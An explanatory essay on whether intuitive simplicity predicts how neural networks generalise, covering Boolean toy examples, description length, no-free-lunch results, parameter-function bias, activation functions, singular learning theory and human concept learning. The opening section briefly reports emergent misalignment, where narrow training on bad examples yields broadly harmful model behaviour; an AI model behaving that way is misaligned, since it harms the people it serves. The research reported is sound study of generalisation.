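# Predicting how neural networks generalise from intuitive judgements of simplicity

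## Why the training data does not settle what a model learns

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets them by running the program on examples, comparing its outputs with the desired ones, and adjusting the weights until the two match. The result is a function that gives an output for every possible input, including the great majority that were not among the examples. The model's behaviour on those unseen inputs is called its *generalisation*, and it is usually what people care about, since a spam filter that sorted only the emails in its training set would be useless.

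People who train neural networks would like to know in advance how the networks will generalise, especially when *fine-tuning*, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset. *Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues) describes fine-tuning on a few examples as a standard practice that often changes behaviour unrelated to those examples. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* argues that developers should be able to predict such changes from the training data alone, before training. The field is some way from that. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) says that prediction still relies on heuristics and that language models have repeatedly surprised researchers. One of its examples is emergent misalignment, where training on narrow bad examples leads to broadly harmful behaviour.

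One such heuristic is that the model will learn the simplest rule that fits the training data. "Simplest" usually refers to *intuitive simplicity*, which is how simple a rule seems to a person without calculation. A very small example shows what must be true for this heuristic to work.

### Sixteen rules for four examples

Suppose a network must learn a *Boolean function*, a rule that maps a string of zeros and ones to a single zero or one. The strings have three bits, so there are eight possible inputs. The training data covers four of them: 000→0, 001→0, 110→1 and 111→1. Each of the four unseen inputs could map to either 0 or 1, so 2⁴ = 16 different rules fit the data perfectly. These are the *candidate rules*. Six of them are below, with their outputs on the unseen inputs.

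| Candidate rule | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First and second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First or second | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority of the three bits | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First bit, except that 101 gives 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Most people who look at the four examples will discard most of the sixteen rules without noticing. The rule in the bottom row fits the examples as well as any other, but it would be an odd one to propose. Intuition therefore narrows the options, but it cannot choose between "first bit" and "second bit", because they are the same rule applied to different positions and neither is simpler. The choice matters because the two rules give opposite answers on all four unseen inputs. A forecaster who picks the wrong one gets all four wrong, whereas tossing a coin would get half of them right on average.

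The first two bits agree in every training example, and a million more examples with that property would not rule out any of the sixteen candidates. The inputs 010, 011, 100 and 101 are *out of distribution*, which means that they differ in kind from the training data.

The distinction is important because learning theory offers strong guarantees for new examples of the same kind. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, explains the simplest of them, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proved in 1984. If a learner considers |H| possible rules, then

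m = (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ)

random examples are enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that any rule which fits them all is right on at least a share 1 − ε of future inputs. There are 256 Boolean functions on three bits, so for 90% accuracy with 95% confidence the formula asks for 86 examples. That is cheap. However, the theorem assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the training inputs, which Aaronson considers its most serious drawback. In the three-bit case the guarantee holds for all sixteen candidates alike, and only for inputs whose first two bits agree.

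The number of candidates grows rapidly with the size of the input. There are 1,024 possible ten-bit strings, so 1,000 different examples leave 24 unseen, and almost 17 million rules fit the examples. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* gives the example of a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 data points, which leaves some 450,000 degrees of freedom. Most of the functions that fit a real dataset would generalise badly, yet trained networks typically arrive at ones that generalise well. The data cannot explain this, since all of these functions fit it.

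### Inductive bias

*Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the training data. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) separates hard restrictions from soft preferences. A programmer fitting a curve to some points can impose a hard restriction by allowing only straight lines, so the learner can never fit a bend. Or the programmer can build in a soft preference by allowing a polynomial with many terms, f(x) = Σ wⱼxʲ, and adding a penalty such as Σ γʲwⱼ² with γ > 1, which penalises each higher power of x more heavily than the one before. If the points lie on a line, countless settings of the coefficients fit them exactly, but the learner settles on the straight line because it has the smallest penalty. If the points bend, the learner uses higher powers as needed.

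Wilson's polynomial has a *simplicity bias*, an inductive bias towards functions that are simple by some stated measure. The programmer wrote that measure into the penalty. In neural networks, much of the inductive bias is *implicit*, meaning that it comes from the architecture and the training procedure without anyone having chosen it. Researchers, including Mingard, Rees and colleagues in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, had to run experiments to find and measure a simplicity bias in networks.

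### What the rule of thumb assumes

An idealised version of the rule of thumb appears in the blog post *Deep Neural Networks are biased, at initialisation, towards simple functions*. An ideal learner would go through all functions, throw out every one that gets a training example wrong, and keep the simplest of the rest. A person who forecasts what a network will learn runs a rough copy of this procedure in their head. They think of some candidates, rank them, and bet on the top one. For that bet to succeed other than by luck, three conditions have to hold:

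1. The network favours simple rules, by some measure, on the task at hand.
2. The network's measure ranks the candidates as the person does, or at least puts the same one on top.
3. The person has listed the rule that the network will learn.

Each condition can fail while the others hold. For example, a network with no preference among the sixteen candidates would learn "first bit" one time in sixteen, and even a sensible ranking of the candidates would not help predict which one it learned.

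An intuitive ranking of rules by simplicity can also differ from a ranking by what a network needs to compute them. Most people would probably call "majority" more complicated than "first bit", because it involves looking at all three positions and counting. But the basic unit of many neural networks multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. One such unit can compute either rule, so the two are equally simple when measured by the number of units. For "majority", the weights are 1, 1 and 1 and the threshold is 2. For "first bit", the weights are 1, 0 and 0 and the threshold is 1.

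A person who sees that the rule "first bit" fits the data may stop looking for others. If the network then learns "second bit", the forecast fails, even though the person would have called that rule just as simple. With three bits, anyone can avoid this by writing out all sixteen candidates in a minute, but nobody can list every candidate for a system that classifies photographs or writes text.

These failures look alike because in each case the model does something the forecaster did not expect. The forecaster can partly tell them apart by judging how simple the learned rule seems. If it seems at least as simple as their own guess, their list of candidate rules was too short. If it still seems contrived, either the network is biased towards a different kind of simplicity or it had no simplicity bias on that task, and telling which requires evidence from many tasks.

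### Description length

It would help to replace the person's sense of simplicity with a calculation. The standard proposal is *description length*, the number of bits needed to write a rule down in a given language. When the language is a general-purpose programming language L, the length of the shortest program that outputs a string x is the Kolmogorov complexity of x:

K_L(x) = min { length of p : p is a program in L that outputs x }

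A string that alternates 0 and 1 a million times has a short description, "a million repetitions of 01". A random-looking string of that length may have no description much shorter than itself. The definition also applies to Boolean functions, since one can write a function as the string of its outputs for the inputs 000 to 111, in order. "First bit" becomes 00001111, "second bit" 00110011 and "majority" 00010111.

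The difficulty is that K_L(x) depends on the language L. The *invariance theorem* limits this dependence. For any two general-purpose languages U and V, there is a constant c such that K_U(x) and K_V(x) differ by at most c for every x. *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) goes through the proof, which uses an interpreter for V written in U. Any V program can then run in U, with only the interpreter's length added. The paper also quotes a 1965 estimate by Andrei Kolmogorov, who supposed that reasonable languages would agree to within hundreds of bits, rather than tens of thousands, so that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* is practically unique.

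A discrepancy of hundreds of bits is negligible for *War and Peace*, but it is far larger than a rule on three bits, which takes only eight bits to write out in full. *LT^2C^2* (2013), a paper on the complexity of short sequences, treats this as a fundamental problem and points out that for any given sequence there is some machine that makes it as simple as possible. We can easily build one for the contrived rule at the bottom of the table by changing an ordinary programming language so that the one-bit program "0" prints 00001011, which is "first bit, except that 101 gives 0", and every other program is a 1 followed by an ordinary program. The new language can still express everything the old one could, and no rule has become more than one bit longer, but the contrived rule is now the simplest of the sixteen.

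To exclude this language as rigged and count only natural ones, we would need a definition of "natural". Leike (2016) reports in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that the search for one has not succeeded. Requiring that a language have a short compiler on some reference machine does not solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the reference machine.

The choice between U and V can still matter for realistic tasks, where the rules are long. A forecast depends on how the candidate rules rank, and the invariance theorem guarantees the same ranking in both only when the gap in length is large. If rule A is longer than rule B by more than 2c bits in U, then A is also longer in V, because translation can shorten A by at most c bits and lengthen B by at most c bits. With a smaller gap, the order may flip, even if both rules run to thousands of bits.

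### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty in 1955 without any mathematics, and Aaronson retells his example with an updated year. Every emerald examined so far is green. This fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, but it fits equally well the hypothesis that they are all green before January 1, 2030 and blue afterwards. The second hypothesis seems worse because of its extra clause. But suppose some people had no words for green and blue, and instead used "grue" for things that are green before that date and blue afterwards, and "bleen" for the reverse. For them, "all emeralds are grue" would be the short hypothesis, and "all emeralds are green" would become "all emeralds are grue before January 1, 2030, and then bleen afterwards".

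Goodman's grue problem also arises in the three-bit example. Someone who has words for the first bit and for whether the first two bits agree, but no word for the second bit, must define "second bit" as "the first bit when the two agree, and its opposite when they do not". This definition has the same form as Goodman's hypothesis, with agreement in place of the date. Someone who has words for the second bit and for agreement, but not for the first bit, would need an equally awkward definition of "first bit".

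Aaronson does not see grue as much of a problem. He thinks that such words go "against the grain of the world", and that the reason lies more in the world than in language. He also argues that a poor vocabulary typically adds no more than a constant factor or a constant number of bits, which matters less as learning problems grow. But he grants that the choice of words could matter for the emeralds themselves, and he makes an exception for languages that differ in what they can express, not just in their vocabulary. A description can be exponentially longer in one such language than in another. For example, Newton's mechanics might look no simpler than the old astronomy of epicycles to somebody without differential equations.

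People and networks may well differ seriously in which rules are simple for them. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) note in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, can't carry out many algorithms with short descriptions because they do a bounded amount of computation on each input.

### No free lunch

Whether a network learns anything useful is a separate question from whether a person can predict what it learns. The basic results on usefulness are the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which the mathematician David Wolpert and others published in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) works through a version with three binary features, and its reasoning applies directly to the four examples above. Whatever a learner answers on the four unseen inputs, it is completely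 right for exactly one of the sixteen candidates, wrong on one input for four candidates, on two inputs for six, on three for four, and on all four for one. If each candidate is equally likely to be the truth, the expected error is exactly one half, whether the learner uses "first bit", the contrived rule in the bottom row, or a coin flip.

The theorem is correct, but it is less alarming than it sounds because it assumes that all rules are equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald find no good argument for this premise. They agree with earlier critics that it amounts to assuming a universe in which nobody can learn anything, since the next label is still fifty-fifty however many examples one has seen. Without the premise, only a weaker result holds: every algorithm that takes in only data does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. Every learner therefore has an inductive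 bias, which suits some situations and not others. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, expresses this dependence as an inner product of two vectors, each with one entry for every possible target function. Roughly, one vector describes the learner, the other describes the world, and performance depends on how well they align.

There is good evidence that real data is far from uniformly random. Among all strings of n bits, at most a fraction 2^(1−k) can be compressed to n − k bits or fewer, so fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by eleven bits or more. But when Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to encode the labels of real tabular and image datasets, the encoding took far fewer bits for most datasets than listing the labels directly. A learner that prefers compressible rules therefore has an advantage on real problems over one with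 no preference.

That advantage depends on the world's rules being simple in the same sense as the rules the network favours. The compressibility of real data is strong evidence against rules that amount to long lists of exceptions, but it is very little help in choosing between two short rules that both fit, as the four training examples require. If the true rule is "first bit" and the network's bias favours "second bit", the network gets all four unseen inputs wrong despite its bias towards simplicity. A forecaster who expected the network to learn "second bit" would still have predicted its behaviour correctly.

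## Which functions networks favour, by theory and by counting

A network has an inductive bias before training. Random weights produce some functions far more often than others, so researchers can measure part of this bias without training data by drawing random weights many times and counting how often each function appears.

### From weights to functions

The *parameter-function map* takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes with those weights. Many settings give the same function, and some functions get a much larger share of the settings than others.

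We can work out the smallest case without an experiment. Take a single unit with one input bit x, a weight w and an offset b, which outputs 1 when wx + b is greater than zero. On input 0 the output depends on whether b is positive, and on input 1 it depends on whether w + b is positive. If we draw w and b independently from the same bell curve centred on zero and plot each pair as a point on a plane, every direction from the origin is equally likely. The pairs that make both b and w + b positive fill a wedge of 135 degrees, so the function "always 1" has a probability of 3/8. By symmetry, so does "always 0". The pairs that produce "copy the input" and "reverse the input" fill a wedge of 45 degrees each, so each of these functions has a probability of 1/8. Although we built in no preference for constant functions, each is three times as likely as either of the others.

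In a larger network the regions are too complicated to measure with geometry, so researchers count instead. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) did this in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, using a network that takes seven bits, passes them through two layers of 40 units and outputs a single bit. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies an *activation function*, here the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For each random draw of the weights, they ran the network on all 128 possible inputs and recorded the function as its string of 128 outputs. The share of draws that produce a function f estimates its probability, P(f).

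There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, such functions, and the network can express almost all of them. Some came up again and again in the experiment, whose largest sample was ten billion draws. If all the functions were equally likely, a sample of that size would almost certainly contain no repeats. The r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸), a pattern known as Zipf's law. By this formula, the most common function accounts for about 1.1% of all draws and the hundredth for about 0.011%. If the pattern holds all the way down the ranking, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, though no sample could be large enough to check this. Drawing the weights from a different distribution had very little effect on the pattern.

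### The simplicity bound

The counts show that the map favours some functions heavily. To say which ones, Valle Pérez and colleagues turned to a bound that two of them had derived earlier with Kamaludin Dingle, for a wide class of maps from inputs to outputs:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) is an estimate of the description length of f, since no program can compute the true Kolmogorov complexity in general. The numbers a and b depend on the network and on how one estimates K, but they are the same for every function. If a = 1 and f is 20 bits more complex than g, the upper bound for f is about a million (2²⁰) times lower than the bound for g, because b cancels in the comparison. If a were 0.5, the same 20 bits would lower the bound by a factor of about a thousand.

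The bound comes from a coding argument. Suppose we send functions as messages, using short codewords for common functions and long ones for rare functions. The best such code uses about log₂(1/P(f)) bits for f, so a function with a probability of one in a thousand gets about ten bits. Anyone who knows the map can work out the code, so a description of the map plus the codeword fully describes f. Therefore K(f) can exceed log₂(1/P(f)) by at most roughly the length of the map's description, and rearranging this gives the bound with a = 1. The bound is informative only if the map has a short description compared with the functions it produces. Neural networks meet this condition once the input is large enough, because "fill in the weights and run the network on every input" is a short description, while most functions have no short description.

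This reasoning shows that a common function must be simple, but not that a simple function must be common, which is the claim a forecaster needs more. A function with a 20-bit description may lie far below its upper bound and be less likely than some function with a 40-bit description. The bound does not even establish that a map is biased, as Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge. A map that gave all 2¹²⁸ functions the same tiny probability would also satisfy it. A further result shows that randomly drawn functions usually lie close to the bound, but a simple function that is almost never drawn hardly affects that result.

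This kind of bias also cannot settle every choice between simple rules, such as the previous section's "first bit" and "second bit". In a network whose units all connect to all inputs, with weights drawn independently from one distribution, swapping two input positions does not change the distribution of the weights. The two rules therefore have exactly the same P(f), and a forecaster who knew it perfectly would still have to guess between them.

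### What the Boolean counts showed

To compare the counts with the bound, Valle Pérez and colleagues needed a number for K(f). They mostly used *Lempel-Ziv complexity*, which comes from a method for compressing files. The method reads through a string and adds a "word" to a dictionary whenever it finds a new pattern, so strings with many repetitions need few words. For 128-bit strings, each word adds 7 to the score, which is averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards. Every function with a high probability had a low complexity.

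They then trained the same kind of network on part of the inputs of various target functions and tested it on the rest. The error rose with the target's complexity. On truly random targets the network did no better than guessing, and sometimes worse, as expected from the no-free-lunch theorems. They also examined a larger, convolutional network for images, using 250 random settings of its weights and 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection. Again, the more probable labellings of the photographs were simpler.

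### Whether training follows the same odds

The usual way to train a network is *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps, each of which reduces the error on a small batch of examples. Nobody trains a real network by drawing random weights until some fit. SGD could itself strongly favour certain functions, in which case the counts for random weights would be a poor guide to trained networks.

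There is a clear standard of comparison. Imagine that we did draw random weights and kept only the draws that fit the training data S. The probability of ending up with a function f that fits would be

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the total probability of all functions that fit. Functions that do not fit get zero. This is Bayes' rule, with P(f) as the prior. The training data eliminates candidates but leaves the odds among the survivors as they were, so if "first bit" was ten times as likely as "majority" before training, it still is afterwards.

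Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether SGD follows these odds. In their main experiment, they trained a network on 10,000 images from the MNIST dataset to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They identified each learned function by its answers on 100 test images, which allows 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, functions that all fit the training data. They trained the network a million times from different starting points and counted how often it reached each function. For the Bayesian comparison, they drew a million functions from a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution that networks with random weights approach as they become very wide.

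The two lists largely agreed. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability in both. A function's two probabilities typically matched to within a factor of ten, which is close given that the average function has a probability of 10⁻³⁰. The samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian draws. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian draws. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for other training methods related to SGD, for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, and for a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. They conclude that the bias comes mainly from the parameter-function map and that the training method makes smaller differences.

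If training does follow these odds, the prior also yields a guarantee. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a theorem which says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected error ε after training on m examples satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1)

The larger the share of random networks that fit the data by chance, P(S), the lower the theorem's upper limit on the error. Even if P(S) is only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the limit is about 7% with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05. On real images, the limits were loose but followed the actual errors. For a convolutional network trained on 10,000 images, the limit was 13.4% against a true error of 2.3% on handwritten digits, and 48.5% against 32.0% on the harder CIFAR-10 photographs.

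This evidence covers only new examples of the same kind as the training data, not the out-of-distribution inputs on which candidate rules give different outputs. It is also strongest for wide networks. Mingard's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, confirms the approximation for wide networks and then examines where it breaks down. The breakdown leads to *feature learning*, in which the network's internal representation of its inputs changes during training. A Gaussian process has no feature learning, so a forecast that relies on P(f) alone will miss whatever feature learning contributes.

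### How much bias is enough

For several years, researchers knew that networks had a simplicity bias and generalised well, but they could not substantially change the bias, so they could not rule out that some other property of the network was responsible. Mingard and colleagues solved this problem in their Occam's razor paper by using a different activation function, tanh, which maps every number to the range from −1 to 1. They built a ten-layer tanh network for the seven-bit task and varied the spread of its initial weights, σ_w, from 1 to 8. When σ_w is large, the network enters a *chaotic regime*, where a small difference between two inputs grows from layer to layer until the outputs are almost unrelated. This weakens the simplicity bias.

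They trained networks with σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8 on 64 of the 128 inputs, a thousand times for each target, and tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the chaotic network (σ_w = 8) made far more errors. It typically learned functions more complex than the target, whereas the σ_w = 1 network most often learned a function simpler than the target. Both did badly on very complex targets.

The chaotic network still had what most people would call a strong preference for simplicity. Its simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. That was not enough, because complex functions are so much more numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so the chance that a random network has complexity K is roughly

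P(K) ≈ 2^K × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K)

With a = 1 the two factors cancel, and the network is about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity. With a = 0.8, each simple function is still far more likely than each complex one, but a level of complexity 100 bits higher is 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely overall. Mingard and colleagues found a nearly flat P(K) for σ_w = 1 and a steep rise towards complex functions for σ_w = 8. In one experiment with 100 training examples, they drew 10,000 samples of each network. All the solutions had a complexity of about 70 or more for σ_w = 8, and about 70 or less for σ_w = 1. A person who saw only the training data and the list of candidate rules could not have predicted this difference.

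*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), the preprint version of the same work, shows how well the prior can predict the result of training. A function that is wrong on a share ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. With an error of 10% and 64 examples, this is about one in 850. Mingard and colleagues took the few most accurate functions at each level of complexity, calculated this probability for them, and multiplied it by P(K). The result closely matched the complexities of the functions that trained networks had learned, for different targets, amounts of data and values of σ_w. However, the method requires knowing the target function, and it predicts only how complex the learned function will be, not which function it is.

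On MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, larger initial weights and more layers also made tanh networks generalise worse, although these systems are too large for the full calculation. Mingard and colleagues say that simplicity is probably one of many inductive biases, and that much of the recent progress in systems such as GPT-4 likely comes from others. A much stronger bias towards simplicity would not necessarily help, because complex functions would become hard to learn even when they are correct. In his thesis, Mingard argues that a prior that follows Zipf's law strikes the right balance and is necessary for efficient learning.

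### Other activation functions

The ReLU network's simplicity bias hardly changes with the initial weights, but it may depend on the ReLU itself. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared many architectures with random weights. Each network took two numbers as input. They evaluated it on a regular grid of points and treated the outputs as a greyscale picture. They mainly measured complexity by *frequency*, which is high when the output rises and falls many times as the inputs change. To calculate it, they split the picture into waves and averaged the waves' frequencies, giving stronger waves more weight.

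Networks with ReLUs gave smooth, low-frequency pictures at any depth and with weights of any size. Close relatives of the ReLU, such as the GELU used in many language models, did nearly the same. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped activation functions, the pictures became much more complex as the weights or the number of layers grew. Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network to a standard range, removed the effect of weight size. Residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass its activation function, reduced the complexity, while multiplying internal signals with each other increased it. The width of the layers made no difference. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. Its pictures looked like white noise, and it was practically useless, although it can be trained like any other network.

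So a bias towards simplicity comes from particular parts of a network, which most popular architectures, including transformers, happen to contain. When Teney and colleagues generated sequences from GPT-2, an early language model, using random instead of trained weights, the sequences were relatively simple and repetitive. Replacing the model's GELUs with ReLUs made the sequences simpler, and using tanh or sine functions instead made them more complex.

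These differences persist after training. In one task the input was a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on the remainder after dividing their sum by M, with M equal to 10, 7 or 4. Most people would find the three versions equally simple, since only one number in the rule changes. But a smaller M makes the label flip more often as the sum increases, so the function has a higher frequency. The ReLU network learned the version with M = 10. On the other two it reached perfect training accuracy but failed on new examples. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three, once the researchers had scaled the inputs to those functions appropriately.

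Teney, Jiang and colleagues, in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, used an optimisation procedure to design the activation function. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop changed that function to improve the results on held-out data. For image classification, the procedure found a function very similar to the GELU, which gained almost nothing over the ReLU. On other tasks it found more irregular functions that did clearly better. Across 16 datasets of tables, these functions let neural networks match decision trees, an older method that usually beats networks on such data. On addition with remainders, the network reached good results about ten times faster. Teney and colleagues suspect that ReLUs suit image tasks so well because researchers settled on them by trial and error, largely on those tasks.

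The activation function can also change which of two rules a network learns when both fit the training data. In another experiment by the same group, each training image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, and either one was enough to predict the label. With ReLUs, the network relied entirely on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. An activation function designed for the purpose made the network rely more on the photograph, with the same training data. The effect was partial, though, and with enough further training the network came to rely mainly on the digit, the simpler feature.

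### Whether any of these measures is a person's

Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the common functions in small networks were simple by Lempel-Ziv complexity, by the size of the shortest logical formula and by how easily a change in the input alters the output. These measures correlated with each other, but not perfectly, and the researchers say it is an open question which one best captures the regularities of the real world.

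The logical formula has the strongest theoretical link to networks. Mingard studies networks with discrete weights and proves that each architecture corresponds to a logical expression made of an "or" of several "and" clauses. The length of the shortest such expression for a function corresponds to the smallest total size of weights that can compute it. Random weights are exponentially more likely to produce functions with shorter expressions. *Weight decay*, a common training technique that continually shrinks the weights, strengthens this bias and improves generalisation.

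We can work out two of these measures by hand for three of the candidate rules from the previous section. The last column counts the inputs for which flipping a single bit can change the output, so a higher number means a more complex rule.

| Rule | Shortest "or" of "and" clauses | Variables in it | Inputs that one flip can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | x₁ | 1 | 8 of 8 |
| First bit, except that 101 gives 0 | (x₁ and x₂) or (x₁ and not x₃) | 4 | 7 of 8 |
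| Majority | (x₁ and x₂) or (x₁ and x₃) or (x₂ and x₃) | 6 | 6 of 8 |

The two measures rank the rules in opposite orders. Most people would probably rank "first bit" as simplest, then "majority", then the rule with the exception, and neither measure gives that order. The rule with the exception has a shorter formula than "majority", because what looks like an arbitrary exception in English has a compact logical form. Rules on three bits are an extreme case, and the measures agree better on longer strings.

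Of the measures here, the formula is closest to how people state a rule in words, but people have words that the formula lacks. "The number of ones is odd" is a short sentence, yet for seven bits the formula needs 64 "and" clauses. Lempel-Ziv complexity is similar to a person's judgement after scanning a string for repetitions, and both can miss a simple rule. The digits of π look random by either method, although a short program generates them. Frequency matches people's preference for a smooth curve through a set of points, but not their sense that dividing by 4 is no harder than dividing by 10.

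These differences don't matter when one rule is short and the other is a list of 64 arbitrary answers, and the counts give the strongest evidence for that comparison. To predict which of two easily stated rules a network will favour, the forecaster would have to know which measure the network follows.

### The local learning coefficient

*Singular learning theory*, developed by the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe, offers a measure that does not depend on writing the function down in any language. It starts from the weights at the end of training and asks how much room there is around them. Let L(w) be the loss, which measures the network's average error with weights w, and let w\* be the trained weights. V(ε) is the volume of nearby weights whose loss is less than ε above that of w\*. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks too, and apart from a slowly changing logarithmic factor,

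V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient*. A low value means that many nearby settings of the weights work almost equally well. If a network has a single weight w and its loss is w², then λ is 1/2, and w must lie within 0.0001 of zero to keep the loss below 10⁻⁸. If the loss is w⁴, then λ is 1/4, and w only has to lie within 0.01 of zero, a range a hundred times as wide.

For a Bayesian learner with n training examples, the theory says that the preferred solutions have a low value of

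n L(w\*) + λ ln n

The first term rewards a good fit and the second penalises complexity. Suppose solution A's loss is 0.001 lower per example than solution B's, but its coefficient is 10 higher. With a thousand examples, A is better by 1 on the first term and worse by 69 on the second, so the learner prefers B. With a million examples, A is better by 1,000 and worse by 138, so the learner prefers A. More data of the same kind can therefore be enough to switch the learner from the simpler solution to the more complex one.

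*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* argues that none of this explains why neural networks generalise. The coefficient describes how much room a solution has among the weights, but a separate argument is needed to show that solutions with more room give the right answers on unseen inputs. One could design a strange network in which the contrived rule takes up most of the room, and the theory would apply equally to that network.

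Defenders can reply that the coefficient does determine an error rate. Watanabe proved that if the model can represent the truth, a Bayesian learner's expected loss on new examples exceeds the lowest possible loss by about λ/n. With λ = 50 and 10,000 examples, the excess is about 0.005. This answers only half of the objection, because it does not explain why the functions that occur in the world should have low coefficients in the networks people use. The same question arises for the counts of P(f), and researchers answer it with evidence that real data is simple by measures such as compressibility. But researchers can estimate the coefficient for large trained networks, where counting functions is impossible.

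The theorem is of limited use for predicting a network's behaviour from its training data, because it too covers only new examples from the same source. The coefficient might still rank the candidate rules, since some may occupy more of the weight space than others. But finding out requires weights that compute each rule, so the forecaster must already have thought of that rule.

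## People and networks given the same examples

The measures in the previous section rank the same rules differently, and none of them is based on asking people. Psychologists have long studied which rules people learn easily, and ease of learning is a reasonable stand-in for how simple a rule seems. More recently, researchers have begun to give people and networks the same examples and compare what each learns.

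### Six ways to sort eight objects

In 1961 the psychologists Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published experiments in which people learned to sort eight objects into two categories of four. The objects differed in three features, each with two possible values. The lecture notes *Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins* give the example of shapes that are big or small, black or white, and triangular or square. If we write each feature as a bit, a way of sorting the objects is a Boolean function on three bits. There are 70 such functions that put four objects in each category, but they reduce to six types because many are the same rule with the features swapped. Sorting by colour and sorting by size are both Type I, for example.

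People found Type I easiest, followed by Type II. Types III, IV and V were about equally hard, and Type VI was the hardest. Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, proposed that a rule's difficulty depends on the length of its shortest logical formula. He built formulas from "and", "or" and "not" and measured their length by counting every appearance of a variable. Unlike the formulas in the previous section, his can have brackets within brackets, which makes some of them shorter.

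| Type | Example | Length, according to Feldman | Shortest possible length | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | First bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| II | The first two bits agree | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| III | First bit if the third is 0, second bit if the third is 1 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| IV | Majority of the three bits | 6 | 5 | 1.5 |
| V | First bit, reversed when the other two are both 1 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| VI | The number of ones is odd | 10 | 10 | 3 |

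Feldman's lengths match the order of difficulty exactly. To test the idea more widely, he ran experiments with 215 people on 41 types of rule with three or four features. The participants saw all the members and non-members of a species of "amoeba" on a screen for 10 to 20 seconds, then classified each amoeba from memory. The amoebas' nuclei differed in shape, size, shading and number. Participants did worse on rules with longer formulas. They also did better when the smaller group was labelled as the species. Together, these two factors explained about half of the variation in performance, and Feldman attributes the rest to unknown strategies and limits on processing.

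The exact match for the six types depends on formulas that are longer than necessary. Feldman used heuristic methods to shorten his formulas, and two of them can be shortened further. The Type III rule in the table is "(x₁ and not x₃) or (x₂ and x₃)", which has four variables, counting repeats, instead of six. Majority is "(x₁ and (x₂ or x₃)) or (x₂ and x₃)", which has five. With these corrections, Types II and III tie, although people find Type II easier, so formula length alone no longer gives the human order. The broad trend does not depend on this tie.

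The last column gives each rule's average *sensitivity*, which is the number of single-bit changes to an input that would change the output, averaged over all eight inputs. By this measure Types III and IV are simpler than Type II, the reverse of the human order. Ranking rules by the number of units a network needs to compute them also reverses Types II and IV. A single unit can compute "majority", as an earlier example showed, but it cannot compute "the first two bits agree". Its weighted sums for 00 and 11 would both have to exceed a threshold that the sums for 01 and 10 do not, which is impossible because the sums for 00 and 11 add up to the same total as those for 01 and 10. Someone who ranked these rules by how easily people learn them could therefore misjudge which one a network would learn first.

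### Which language people use

In *The logic of human learning* (2000), a commentary on Feldman's paper, Chater called the result important within the restricted domain of Boolean concepts and asked how far it would extend. In *Categorization Under Complexity* (2002), Fass and Feldman found that description length also accounted well for how people learned a wide range of two-dimensional categories. Still, "and", "or" and "not" are only one possible vocabulary for describing rules.

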